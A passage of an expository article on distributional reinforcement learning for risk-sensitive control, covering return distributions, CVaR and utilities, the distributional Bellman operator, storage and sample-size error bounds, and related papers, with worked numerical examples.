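# Distributional reinforcement learning as a basis for risk-sensitive control

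## Returns, utilities and attitudes to risk in sequential decisions

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent (usually a computer program) learns by trial which actions bring it the most reward over time. Most of its methods estimate the total reward that a policy, or way of acting, will collect on average. Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the whole probability distribution of that total. Richard Bellman, whose equations underlie the field, wrote in 1957 that the accepted idea was "to use some average of the possible outcomes" to value a policy (quoted in Bellemare's lecture slides, *Distributional Reinforcement Learning*). But a plan that pays 50 for certain has the same average as one that pays 100 or nothing on a coin toss, and few people with rent to pay would treat the two as equal.

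In sequential decisions, the right cautious choice can depend on how much reward the agent has already collected. So even if an agent knows the full distribution of total reward that each available action leads to, taking the action whose bad outcomes are least bad does not generally produce the best cautious behavior.

### Markov decision processes and the mean return

The standard model of sequential choice is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each step (possibly random), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. At every step the agent observes the state x, takes an action a, receives a reward R and moves to a next state X′. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action.

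A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Under a Markov policy the choice depends only on the current state, and possibly on the time step. Under a history-dependent policy it may depend on everything that has happened so far. The return is the total reward from some point on, with later rewards discounted:

G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 100 that arrives after ten steps adds about 35 to the return. In tasks that end after a fixed number of steps, γ is often 1. The return is random because rewards, transitions and sometimes the policy are random. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017) emphasize in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* that this randomness is different from uncertainty about the environment. For example, an agent with a perfect model of a roulette wheel still does not know where the ball will land.

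For a fixed policy, write Q(x, a) for the mean return from taking action a in state x and following the policy afterwards. The ordinary Bellman equation ties this mean to the means one step later:

Q(x, a) = E[R] + γ E[Q(X′, A′)]

Here E stands for the average over chance, and A′ is the action the policy takes in X′. The equation holds because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. If the immediate reward is 10 and the agent then lands, with equal chance, in a state worth 100 or a state worth 40, the value at γ = 0.9 is 10 + 0.9 × 70 = 73. To find the best policy, one puts a maximum in place of the policy's own next action:

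Q⋆(x, a) = E[R] + γ E[max over a′ of Q⋆(X′, a′)]

Either equation also works as an update rule. From any starting guess, with γ below 1, each round of updating multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the estimates converge. An agent that knows Q⋆ acts optimally by choosing greedily, taking the action with the highest Q⋆ in its current state. This avoids listing every deterministic Markov policy, of which there are about a trillion with 20 states and 4 actions.

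The second equation does not refer to the past, but an agent with a memory could not achieve a higher mean return. RL Theory's *The Fundamental Theorem*, a set of online lecture notes, proves this using a policy's occupancy measure, which is the expected discounted number of times the policy takes each action in each state. The mean return is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the mean reward for that state and action. For any history-dependent policy, we can build a Markov policy that chooses each action in a state with probability equal to the fraction of the original policy's expected discounted visits to that state in which it takes that action. From the same starting point, the two policies have the same occupancy measure and therefore the same mean return, so no history-dependent policy can beat the best Markov one. *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process* (2026) notes that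 choosing actions at random does not raise the best mean either, so a deterministic Markov policy is usually enough.

The Markov twin has the same mean return as the original policy, but its return distribution can differ. Suppose there is one state, two steps, no discounting, and two actions with rewards 1 and 0. One policy chooses its first action by a fair coin toss and repeats it at the second step, so its return is 2 or 0 with equal probability. Its Markov twin tosses a new coin at each step, so its return is 1 in half of all runs. Both policies have a mean return of 1, but anyone who cares about the spread of the return will distinguish between them. The argument from occupancy measures therefore doesn't show that memory is useless to such a person.

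### Utility of the whole return

The oldest way to describe an agent's attitude to risk is with a utility function u, which assigns a number to each possible return G. The agent's expected utility is E[u(G)], where u is applied once to the whole return. If u is concave, meaning that each extra unit of return adds less utility than the one before, the agent is risk-averse. If u is convex, the agent is risk-seeking. If u is linear and increasing, the agent ranks its options by their mean return.

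Bäuerle and Rieder's *More Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* works with the certainty equivalent, the sure amount that has the same utility as the gamble. With u = √, a coin toss between 40 and 60 has a certainty equivalent of 49.49, so the agent would accept about half a unit less than the mean to avoid the risk. For small gambles, the amount given up is roughly half the variance times −u″/u′, the Arrow–Pratt measure of risk aversion. For the square root, this ratio is 1/(2y) at an amount y, so the agent becomes less risk-averse as it grows richer. If it already held 1,000, it would give up only about 0.02 to avoid the same coin toss. Under exponential utility, −exp(−kx) with k positive, the ratio is instead k everywhere, and the ranking of gambles does not change with the amount already held. Much of the older literature on "risk-sensitive" MDPs, starting with Howard and Matheson's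 1972 paper, deals only with the exponential case.

Applying u to the whole return is different from applying it to each reward and adding up the results. The second is much easier to optimize, since it only relabels the rewards of an ordinary MDP, and it is tempting for that reason. With u = √ and no discounting, the two come apart even when nothing is random:

| Rewards over two steps | Mean of √(return) | Mean of the sum of √(reward) |
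|---|---|---|
| 50, then 50 | 10 | 14.14 |
| 100, then 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Each 50 or 0 by coin toss, both always equal | 5 | 7.07 |
| Each 50 or 0 by coin toss, always opposite | 7.07 | 7.07 |

The first two rows both return 100 for certain, but the per-step sum is higher for the even stream. Maximizing it therefore means preferring smooth rewards over time, which may suit someone who consumes each reward as it arrives but has nothing to do with risk to the total. In the last two rows, the per-step sum is 7.07 for both streams even though their risks differ. One returns 100 or nothing, while the other always returns 50 because a bad first step guarantees a good second one. An agent that maximizes the per-step sum thus has no reason to hedge by making a later choice that offsets an earlier loss.

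### CVaR and distorted expectations

Caution can also be expressed without any utility function. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, at level α is the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes. Take a plan that returns 100 with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1. Its mean is 89. The worst 20% of outcomes consists of the entire 10% chance of −10 and another 10% taken from the outcomes of 100, so the CVaR at 20% is

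(0.1 × (−10) + 0.1 × 100) / 0.2 = 45.

The CVaR is −10 at α = 10% and equals the ordinary mean at α = 100%. A related measure, value at risk, is just the α-quantile of the return. At α = 20%, this plan's value at risk is 100, the return at the edge of the worst 20% of outcomes. If the bad outcome were −10,000, the value at risk would still be 100, but the CVaR would fall to −4,950.

CVaR belongs to a larger family. List the outcomes of a gamble from worst to best and let F⁻¹(τ) be the return at position τ between 0 and 1, so that F⁻¹(0.5) is the median. The mean is the plain average of F⁻¹(τ) over all positions. A distortion function β, which rises from 0 at τ = 0 to 1 at τ = 1, changes the weights. The distorted expectation is

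∫ β′(τ) F⁻¹(τ) dτ,

where the slope β′(τ) is the weight on position τ. A concave β is steep at first and flat later, so bad outcomes count for more. Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, give CVaR as the case β(τ) = min(τ/α, 1). At α = 20% the weight is 5 on the worst fifth and zero on the rest, which yields 45 again for the plan above. A gentler choice is β(τ) = 1 − (1 − τ)². Its distorted expectation is the mean of the worse of two independent draws, here 79.1.

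One can also compute a distorted expectation by drawing τ uniformly between 0 and 1, transforming it, and averaging the returns at the transformed quantile levels. The transformation must then be the inverse of β. For CVaR at 20% it is τ ↦ 0.2τ, which confines the draws to the worst fifth of returns. Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, write both versions with the same β, and Marthe and colleagues make the same mistake in their verbal description. Implementing the wrong version can make a cautious agent risk-seeking.

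A concave utility and a concave distortion explain caution differently. A concave utility leaves probabilities unchanged but values each additional unit of money less than the last, whereas a concave distortion leaves amounts unchanged but gives more weight to outcomes that are bad relative to the others. The difference shows up in small gambles. Consider a coin toss between 49 and 51, and one between 40 and 60. The square-root agent would give up about 0.005 to avoid the risk in the first and about 0.5 to avoid it in the second, a hundred times as much for ten times the stake. An agent using the "worse of two draws" distortion would give up 0.5 and 5, in proportion to the stake. Its ranking of gambles also stays the same if every amount doubles or if it receives a fixed sum beforehand.

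The two accounts also rest on different axioms. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that anyone whose choices obey four axioms behaves as though maximizing an expected utility. Under the disputed axiom, independence, someone who prefers gamble A to gamble B should also prefer a coin toss between A and some third gamble to a coin toss between B and that third gamble. People regularly violate it. Yaari (1987), in *The Dual Theory of Choice under Risk*, required independence for mixtures of payments instead of mixtures of probabilities. To mix payments, one holds half of each gamble, arranged so that their payments rise and fall together, rather than tossing a coin between them. Anyone whose choices obey the modified axioms behaves as though maximizing a distorted expectation.

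Dabney and colleagues overstate the case when they call the two approaches "fundamentally equivalent". By CVaR at 20%, a sure 50 beats the plan above, which scores 45. If a fair coin toss comes first, with heads paying 100 and tails giving either the sure 50 or the plan, the preference reverses. With the sure 50 on tails, the CVaR is 50. With the plan on tails, the chance of −10 drops to 5% and the CVaR is (0.05 × (−10) + 0.15 × 100) / 0.2 = 72.5. No utility function can reproduce both choices. In a sequential problem the coin often comes first and the decision second, so an agent that plans before the toss and one that decides after tails make different choices. This time inconsistency accounts for much of the difficulty with cautious agents.

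### Evaluation and control

Policy evaluation and control are easily confused. Policy evaluation means working out what a fixed policy yields, while control means finding the best policy for a stated objective. Marthe and colleagues call control "planning" when the agent already knows the probabilities and rewards. When the objective is the mean return, moving from evaluation to control takes only a small change, because the two Bellman equations differ only in the maximum.

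For objectives other than the mean, it is harder to get from evaluating policies to finding the best one. Once a policy's return distribution is known, its expected utility, its CVaR and any distorted expectation can be calculated directly. But the agent still does not know which of the trillion policies to evaluate, or whether the best policy is among them. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) points out that for many of these objectives, no Markov policy that applies the same rule at every time step is optimal. Decades earlier, Sobel (1982), in *The variance of discounted Markov decision processes*, derived formulas for the variance and higher moments of the return and discussed the obstacles to using them to maximize the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation.

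Interest in more than the mean return goes back to 1973, when Jaquette, in *Markov Decision Processes with a New Optimality Criterion*, ranked policies by their mean return and broke ties by the smaller second moment, then the larger third, and so on. Chung and Sobel (1987) studied equations for the complete return distribution. Morimura and colleagues (2010) brought into reinforcement learning an explicit distributional Bellman operator, which builds the return distribution at a state from the immediate reward and the return distributions at the next states. The current work began in 2017, when Bellemare and colleagues argued that the distribution should be central to reinforcement learning in general. They reported record scores on a number of Atari games with an agent that learned full return distributions but still chose its actions by their means.

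## Computing the return distribution of a fixed policy

The ordinary Bellman equation for the mean has a counterpart for the return itself. Write Z(x, a) for the random return from taking action a in state x and following the policy afterwards. Then

Z(x, a) =ᴰ R + γZ(X′, A′),

where =ᴰ means that the two sides have the same probability distribution. Bellemare and colleagues call this the distributional Bellman equation. Averaging both sides gives back the ordinary one.

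### One update by hand

Suppose the reward is 0 or 10 with equal chance and the discount factor is 0.9. Suppose also that the return from the next state, independently of the reward, is 0 with probability 0.2 or 100 with probability 0.8. Discounting shrinks the later returns to 0 and 90, and the reward then splits each of them in two:

| Reward | Discounted later return | Total | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
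| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 |
| 0 | 90 | 90 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 |
| 10 | 90 | 100 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 |

The mean is 77, which agrees with the ordinary Bellman equation (5 + 0.9 × 80 = 77). The distribution also shows a 20% chance of a return of 10 or less.

The return distribution depends on whether the reward and the later return are independent, even though the mean does not. Suppose the later returns of 0 and 100 belong to two different next states, and the reward of 10 occurs only on transitions to the state with return 100. The totals are then 0, 90 and 100 with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The mean is still 77, but the CVaR at 20% falls from 5 to 0. When rewards and next states are linked, the update must therefore use their joint probabilities. For each pair of reward and next state, it shrinks the next state's return distribution by the discount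 factor and shifts it by the reward, then mixes the results according to those probabilities.

The same calculation works when the distributions at the next states are only guesses. The distributional Bellman operator takes a guessed distribution for each state-action pair and uses the rewards, the transition probabilities and the fixed policy to update them all. The true return distributions are the ones it leaves unchanged.

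### Why repeated updates converge

To show that repeated updates approach the true distributions, we need a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The Wasserstein distance lines up the outcomes of both from worst to best and averages the gaps:

W₁(U, V) = ∫ |F_U⁻¹(τ) − F_V⁻¹(τ)| dτ,

with τ running from 0 to 1. No other way of pairing the outcomes gives a smaller average gap. For example, a return of 0 (probability 0.2) or 100 (probability 0.8) has the same mean as a sure 80, but the distance between them is 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 20 = 32.

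If we measure the distance between two sets of guesses by the largest Wasserstein distance at any state and action, each update multiplies that distance by at most γ. We can show this by pairing the outcomes of the two updates at one state and action so that both draw the same reward and move to the same next state. The reward shifts both totals equally and cancels out, while discounting multiplies the remaining gap by γ. Mixing over next states cannot make the average gap larger than the largest one at any single next state. The Wasserstein distance uses the best pairing, so it is no larger than the average gap under this one.

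In the example above, replacing the later return with a sure 80 gives totals of 72 and 82 with equal probability. The distance between this distribution and that of the four totals in the table is 26.8, which is below the guaranteed upper bound of 0.9 × 32 = 28.8.

An operator that shrinks distances in this way is a contraction, and by Banach's fixed-point theorem it has exactly one fixed point, which repeated updates approach from any start. Here the fixed point is the set of true return distributions. If the first guess is off by at most 100 and γ is 0.9, 44 updates bring every distribution to within 1 of the truth. Bellemare and colleagues proved the contraction for Wasserstein distances, which average the p-th power of the gaps, for any p of at least 1, so the moments of the return converge too.

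The result depends on the choice of distance. The operator is not a contraction in total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For example, a certain return of 0 and a certain return of 1 are at the maximum total variation distance from each other. Discounting by 0.9 reduces the return of 1 to 0.9, but the total variation distance stays the same. The operator is also not a contraction in the Kolmogorov distance or the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

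Without discounting, the argument does not establish any shrinkage. But we don't need it if the task ends after a fixed number of steps. We can then compute the exact distributions in a single pass, working backwards from the end, where no reward remains.

### How programs store a distribution

The exact update is rarely practical, for two reasons. First, the return distribution can be too large to store. In the worked example, two later returns became four totals, and another such step could make eight. Marthe and colleagues note that the number of possible returns may grow exponentially with the number of steps. Some return distributions even have infinitely many possible values. In an example from Bellemare and colleagues, an action gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability at every step, forever, with γ = 1/2. The rewards are then the digits of a random binary number, and the return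 is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2. Second, an agent usually does not know the transition probabilities and has to learn from sampled steps. *An Analysis of Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives both reasons for approximating the operator.

C51, the Atari agent that Bellemare and colleagues built, stores probabilities at fixed locations. It uses 51 equally spaced returns from −10 to 10, and a neural network outputs a probability for each. After an update the shifted and shrunken returns usually fall between these locations, so the program divides the probability of each one between its two neighbors, giving more to the nearer. With locations at 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100, the four totals in the table become:

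| Location | 0 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.64 |

The mean is still 77, though the distribution is slightly wider than before. Returns beyond either end of the grid are assigned to the location at that end, so the designer needs to know roughly what range of returns to expect.

C51 then trains its network to predict the probabilities obtained from each sampled step, much as one trains a classifier. Minimizing the Wasserstein distance to sampled returns can produce the wrong distribution, even though the convergence proof uses that distance. Suppose the true return is 100 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, and the agent predicts 100 with probability q and 0 otherwise. The distance from the prediction to a single observed return is 100(1 − q) after a 100 and 100q after a 0. The average of these distances is 80 − 60q, which is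 smallest at q = 1, so the agent would learn to predict 100 with certainty.

*Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (Dabney, Rowland and colleagues, 2017) avoids this by fixing the probabilities and moving the locations. Its agent, QR-DQN, stores N returns, each with probability 1/N. W₁ is minimized when these returns are at the midpoints of N slices of equal probability. With N = 4, the midpoints are the quantiles at 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, which for the four totals in the table are 10, 90, 100 and 100. This method doesn't need a range fixed in advance. But the mean of the stored returns is 75, not 77, and the 10% chance of getting nothing is not represented.

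The agent can learn a quantile from samples by quantile regression. For the quantile at position τ, it moves its estimate up by a small step times τ whenever a sampled return lies above it, and down by the same step times 1 − τ whenever one lies below. At τ = 0.125, an upward move is one seventh the size of a downward move, so the two balance when an eighth of the samples fall below the estimate. The paper's formula has the correct weights, but its verbal description swaps them. The corresponding loss, unlike the Wasserstein distance, is an average over individual samples, so updates from single samples move the estimate in the right direction on average.

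Both schemes still converge for a fixed policy. Dabney and colleagues proved that an exact update followed by the quantile approximation is a contraction in W∞, the largest gap between two quantile functions. The fixed-location scheme contracts in a different distance, at the slower rate √γ. The limits generally only approximate the true distribution, with an error that depends on the number of locations or quantiles.

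### Which summaries need the full distribution?

An agent that needs only the mean return can skip all this work, since the means at the next states are enough to update it. In *Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Rowland, Dadashi and colleagues (2019) asked which other statistics have this property. They call a set of statistics Bellman closed if one formula, the same for every MDP, gives their values at a state and action from the rewards, the transitions, the discount factor and the values of the same statistics one step later.

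The second moment, E[Z²], is a good example. Write Z′ for the return from the next state and expand the square:

E[(R + γZ′)²] = E[R²] + 2γE[RZ′] + γ²E[Z′²].

In the worked example the reward is independent of the later return, so E[RZ′] = 5 × 80 = 400. With E[R²] = 50 and E[Z′²] = 8,000, the second moment of the return is 50 + 720 + 6,480 = 7,250. The four totals in the table give the same number. The calculation used only the mean and second moment of the later return. In general, computing the k-th moment requires no moments of the later return above the k-th, so the first k moments form a closed set.

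The mean and second moment give the variance, here 7,250 − 77² = 1,321. The variance at a state can't be computed from the variances at the next states alone. Suppose a state leads with equal probability to two others, one with a certain return of 0 and the other with a certain return of 100. Both of their variances are zero, but the variance at the first state is 2,500 without discounting. Bellemare and colleagues claim that the operator contracts variances, but in their proof they average the variances at the next states and leave out the spread between the means.

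Rowland and colleagues proved that with discounting, moments are essentially the only statistics of the form E[h(Z)], for some function h, that form finite closed sets. In such a set, each h(r + γx) must be a weighted sum of the set's functions, plus a constant, for every reward r. Only polynomials, exponentials and their products can be shifted by any r and still be weighted sums of a finite set of functions. Discounting then rules out the exponentials because it turns exp(λx) into exp(λγx), which has a different rate and would also have to be in the set. Adding it would then require exp(λγ²x), and so on without end.

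Without discounting the rate doesn't change, and exponentials survive. As Marthe and colleagues set out, the closed sets then consist of functions of the form xˡ exp(λx), that is, moments times exponentials. Exponential utility has a particularly simple recursion:

E[exp(−kZ)] = E[exp(−kR) exp(−kZ′)].

For most other utilities, no finite set of averages is enough. Under a square-root utility, for example, a sure return of 25 and a coin toss between returns of 0 and 100 both have an expected utility of 5. If a reward of 11 comes first, with no discounting, the expected utilities become 6 and about 6.93. An agent that had stored only the 5 could not determine which new value was correct.

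Quantiles have a similar problem. *Bellman Unbiasedness* (Cho, Han and colleagues, 2024) gives an example much like this one. A state leads with equal chance to A or B. At A the return is 0 with probability 0.2 and 100 with probability 0.8, so the median is 100. At B it is 0 with probability 0.6 and some amount k between 0 and 100 with probability 0.4, so the median is 0 whatever k is. At the first state, ignoring rewards and discounting, the return is 0, k or 100 with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. Its median is therefore k, which cannot be computed from the medians at A and B.

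In 2023 Marthe and colleagues described quantiles and CVaR as not known to belong to any closed set. Cho and colleagues have since argued that no finite set containing quantiles is closed. Varying the other branch can make any possible return at B determine the quantile at the first state, so the other statistics in the set would have to identify the entire distribution at B. A contrived statistic could do this by encoding the whole distribution in the digits of one number, so the result is best read as applying to statistics that discard some information about the distribution.

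The same reasoning applies to CVaR. In the earlier example, a coin toss decided between a sure 100 and a plan that returns 100 with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1. The gamble's CVaR at 20% was 72.5, which is the plan's own CVaR at 40%. With other odds, we would need the plan's CVaR at other levels. A closed set containing CVaR at one level would therefore have to determine it at every level, which amounts to knowing the full distribution.

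CVaR is easy to compute at the two extremes of α. At α = 100% it is the mean, and as α approaches zero it approaches the worst possible return. The worst return is also closed, because it equals the minimum, over possible next states, of the lowest possible reward plus γ times the worst return from that next state. Cho and colleagues point out that it is still hard to learn from samples, because a handful of sampled next states may not include the worst one. Most risk-averse objectives lie between the extremes, where the full distribution is worth computing.

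C51 and QR-DQN also store only finitely many numbers, and these are not closed sets. Both algorithms still work because they treat the numbers as a complete distribution, update that distribution, and then summarize it again. Rowland and colleagues showed that the conversion from numbers to a distribution matters when learning expectiles, which generalize the mean as quantiles generalize the median. When they treated the stored expectiles as possible returns, the estimated distribution in a chain of six states soon collapsed to a single value. The estimates stayed accurate through many updates when they first constructed a distribution that had the stored expectiles.

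### What a correct distribution allows

Suppose the agent knows the return distributions of three policies. Policy A has the distribution from the worked example, policy B returns 40 or 100 with equal probability, and policy C always returns 60.

| Policy | Mean | Certainty equivalent under √ | CVaR at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 77 | 65.8 | 5 |
| B | 70 | 66.6 | 40 |
| C | 60 | 60 | 60 |

A different policy is best in each column. If the person in charge becomes more cautious, or replaces a utility function with a limit on the probability of a return below 50, the agent can apply the new measure to the distributions it already has, without collecting new experience or repeating any updates. This shows which of the three policies is best under the new measure, though a policy that nobody evaluated may be better than all three.

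Changing the rewards is harder to handle, because a stored return distribution does not record which states produced the reward. For mean returns, the established solution is the successor representation, which is the occupancy measure over states from a given starting state. Combining it with any new set of rewards gives the new mean return.

*A Distributional Analogue to the Successor Representation* (Wiltzer, Farebrother and colleagues, 2024) extends this to the whole distribution by recording the visits of individual runs, not only their average. Its example is a T-shaped maze in which a policy walks to the fork and then goes back, right or left with probabilities 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3. Each choice produces its own pattern of discounted visits. If a new reward function makes the three patterns worth 0, 60 and 90, the return takes those values with the same three probabilities. The average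 pattern would give only the mean, 60.

These patterns obey their own distributional Bellman equation, in which the pattern from a state is one visit to that state plus γ times the pattern from the random next state. Its operator is again a contraction, in a Wasserstein distance between distributions of patterns. For large problems, Wiltzer and colleagues approximate the distribution with a collection of generative models, each of which samples states according to one typical pattern. With these models, they can estimate the CVaR of an existing policy for a reward function that was unknown during training.

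The method requires the reward to be a fixed function of the state. If a state gives a random reward at each visit, the discounted number of visits does not determine the spread of the return, because random rewards partly average out over several visits with small weights but not over a single visit with a large weight. The visit patterns also depend on the policy, so the agent has to learn them again after the policy changes.

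## Accuracy of learned return distributions and their effect on average performance

A learned return distribution differs from the true one because the program stores a limited number of values and learns from a limited number of samples. Errors that hardly change the mean can greatly affect a risk-averse agent's choices, which may depend on a small part of the distribution.

### How storage errors reach a risk estimate

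Marthe and colleagues bound the error from storing N quantiles per state and action. Suppose a task lasts H steps without discounting and the reward at each step varies over a range ΔR. Returns then span at most HΔR, and replacing a distribution on that range with N quantiles moves it by a Wasserstein distance of at most HΔR/2N. The Bellman update does not increase the distance, so at worst the errors of the H steps add up:

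W₁ error ≤ H²ΔR / 2N.

A task twice as long therefore needs four times as many quantiles for the same guarantee.

The error in an expected utility or a distorted expectation is at most this distance times L, the steepest slope of the utility or distortion function. For CVaR, L is 1/α, because CVaR averages over only the worst fraction α of outcomes, and the whole discrepancy might lie there. For the "worse of two draws" distortion, L is 2. With exponential utility, L can grow exponentially with the range of returns, so the exact recursion is a better choice.

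Value at risk has no such bound. If a policy returns 0 with probability 0.1 and 100 otherwise, its 10% value at risk is 0. Lowering that probability to 0.099 moves the distribution by a Wasserstein distance of only 0.1, but the value at risk jumps to 100.

To test their bounds, Marthe and colleagues used a chain of 70 steps with a single action and a reward of 0 or 1, equally likely, at each step. The return has the same distribution as the number of heads in 70 fair coin tosses, so they could compute it exactly and compare it with an approximation that used 1,000 quantiles. The bound on the Wasserstein error is 70²/2,000 = 2.45. The bound on the CVaR error is 9.8 at α = 25% and 24.5 at α = 10%. The true CVaR at 10% is about 27.7, so the bound at that level is nearly worthless. Guaranteeing an error of at most 1 there would take 24,500 quantiles.

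Marthe and colleagues measured a Wasserstein error of about half the bound. The gap was wider for CVaR, and they divided the bound by five to plot it beside the measured errors. Those errors also grew with the square of the horizon. The experiment isolates storage error because the program was given all the probabilities.

### Errors in the tail

An agent that learns from experience also has to estimate the tail from few examples. Suppose each episode under a policy returns −10,000 with probability 0.1% and 100 otherwise. The policy's CVaR at 1% is 0.1 × (−10,000) + 0.9 × 100 = −910. After 1,000 episodes, the worst 1% consists of ten episodes. There is a 37% chance that none of them returned −10,000, in which case the estimate is 100. There is a 26% chance that two or more did, in which case the estimate is −1,920 or lower.

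Troop, Godin and Yu (2019), in *Risk-Averse Action Selection Using Extreme Value Theory Estimates of the CVaR*, address this high variance by fitting a standard tail shape, the generalized Pareto distribution, to the outcomes beyond some threshold and extrapolating from it. This improved on plain averaging for some of the distributions they tried. The threshold is hard to choose because, as *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients* (2024) explains, one too close to the ordinary outcomes biases the fit, while one too far out leaves too few data points. *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory* (2023) applies the same idea to the tails of learned return distributions. Extrapolation helps when disasters are larger versions of ordinary losses. In the example above, ordinary episodes contain no information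 about the disaster, so a curve fitted to them could not predict it.

The way the return distribution is stored also introduces errors. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning for an Options Market Maker* (2026) describes an agent with 99 quantiles, only one of which falls in the worst 1% of returns. Training on CVaR at 1% would therefore have been the same as training on value at risk at 1%, and the agent could not have distinguished a bad tail from a catastrophic one. A network that can output any quantile removes this limit, but it doesn't supply the missing data about the tail.

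Fixed-location methods such as C51 instead overestimate the variance, as Dabney and colleagues note. Each time an update splits probability between neighboring locations, it adds variance of up to a quarter of the squared spacing. C51's locations are 0.4 apart, so each update can add 0.04. With a discount factor of 0.99, these additions can accumulate to a variance of about 0.04/(1 − 0.99²) ≈ 2, or a standard deviation of 1.4. C51 can thus attribute noticeable risk to a return that is certain. Finer spacing reduces this error, but with a fixed number of locations it also narrows the range and cuts off more of the extreme returns. Chang, Osa and Harada (2026), in *Learning the Supports for Categorical Critic in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that no single range suits every policy an agent passes through during training.

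Low training loss doesn't guarantee an accurate distribution. Flow-matching critics, a recent kind of return estimator, use a neural network to turn random noise into a sampled return in several small steps. Groom, Darvariu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantile-Coupled Flow Matching for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, show that the usual loss for these critics does not control the Wasserstein error, because it pairs noise values with target returns arbitrarily. When they paired them by rank instead, the critics recovered return distributions with several peaks more accurately.

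### How many samples are needed?

Learning a whole distribution need not take many more samples than learning its mean. Peng, Zhang and Zhang (2024), in *Statistical Efficiency of Distributional Temporal Difference Learning*, studied a fixed policy in a small MDP with rewards between 0 and 1, where each update receives a fresh sample from every state. To bring the Wasserstein error W₁ below ε, the fixed-location method needs about

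1 / (ε²(1 − γ)³)

updates, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Learning the mean to the same accuracy takes the same order of samples. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 100,000. The theorem also asks for more than 4/(ε²(1 − γ)³) locations, which is 400,000 in this case, far more than the 51 in C51.

The equality between mean and distribution doesn't hold for every quantity a risk-sensitive agent might need. Using the W₁ bound to guarantee an error of at most 0.1 in the CVaR at 1% requires a distribution accurate to 0.001, which takes 10,000 times as many updates as accuracy to 0.1. This is a worst-case figure, and estimating the CVaR directly may take far fewer. Distances that penalize large gaps more heavily are also harder to reduce. For W₂, which averages squared gaps, the number of updates that guarantees an error of ε grows as 1/ε⁴.

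Later work extends the result from tables to linear approximation, where estimates are weighted sums of given features. *Finite Sample Analysis of Distributional TD Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Peng, Jin and colleagues, 2025) again shows that learning the distribution takes no more samples than learning the mean. *Accelerated Distributional Temporal Difference Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Jin, Peng and colleagues, 2025) gives bounds that stop depending on the number of locations once that number is large. These theorems concern policy evaluation and do not cover the neural networks in agents such as C51.

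### Chance and ignorance

Even a perfectly accurate return distribution reflects only chance, not the agent's ignorance of its environment. Dabney and colleagues call these intrinsic and parametric uncertainty; other authors call them aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

Suppose an agent has tried one action a thousand times, with returns spread evenly between 40 and 60, and another action once, with a return of 50. The estimated distribution for the first action has a CVaR at 10% of about 41. The estimated distribution for the second is a single point at 50, so its CVaR is 50. A risk-averse agent that relies on these estimates would prefer the second action, even though it has tried it only once.

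An agent that should be cautious about the unknown needs an estimate of its own uncertainty that is separate from the return distribution, such as a probability distribution over possible models of the environment. A neural network outputs a return distribution even for states unlike any in its training data, and the width of that distribution depends on how the network generalizes and may not reflect the lack of data.

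### When decisions come very often

An action that lasts a millisecond usually has little effect on the total return. In *Action Gaps and Advantages in Continuous-Time Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Wiltzer, Bellemare and colleagues (2024) studied how return distributions change as the time h between decisions shrinks. The agent takes one action for time h and then follows a fixed policy. As h approaches zero, the return distributions for all actions converge to that of the policy, so even a small estimation error can change which action ranks higher.

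In one example, one action leaves a position unchanged, and the other gives it an upward drift of 10 per unit of time plus random motion. The reward rate equals the position, the task lasts 10 units of time, and the policy always stands still. Taking the moving action for a short time h and then following the policy shifts the position for the rest of the task, which gives a return with a mean of about 100h and a standard deviation of about 10√h. At h = 0.01 both are 1, but at h = 0.0001 the mean is 0.01 and the standard deviation is 0.1, because the mean shrinks much faster as h approaches zero. An agent that compares the two actions by CVaR at 10% therefore prefers to stand still whenever h is below about 0.03, despite the favorable drift.

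The paper proves that for a broad class of problems the distance between the distributions shrinks at least as fast as √h, and in some problems no faster. Differences between means shrink in proportion to h, so no single rescaling can preserve both. Dividing the differences by h keeps the means apart but makes the spread very large. Dividing by √h keeps the spread stable, but the gap between the means still disappears.

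Wiltzer and colleagues chose √h. Their agent learns the policy's quantiles and, for each action, the rescaled difference between that action's quantiles and the policy's. They call this difference the superiority. In simulated option trading, the agent had the best average returns at all but the two lowest decision frequencies. At 35 decisions per second, it also did better than QR-DQN when both chose actions by CVaR.

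Their claim that the superiority always ranks actions correctly under a distorted expectation holds only if the quantile differences stay in their original order. Suppose the policy returns 0 or 100 with equal chance and some action returns a sure 50. The quantile differences (action minus policy) are +50 in the lower half and −50 in the upper half. CVaR at 50% averages the lower half, so it correctly favors the action. But if the differences are treated as a distribution and sorted, the −50 comes first and the safer action looks worse.

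### What a learned model must preserve

An agent can plan for the highest mean return with a learned model of the environment if the model gives the right mean return for every policy, a property called proper value equivalence. *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Kastner, Erdogdu and Farahmand, 2023) shows that this property is not enough for a risk-averse agent.

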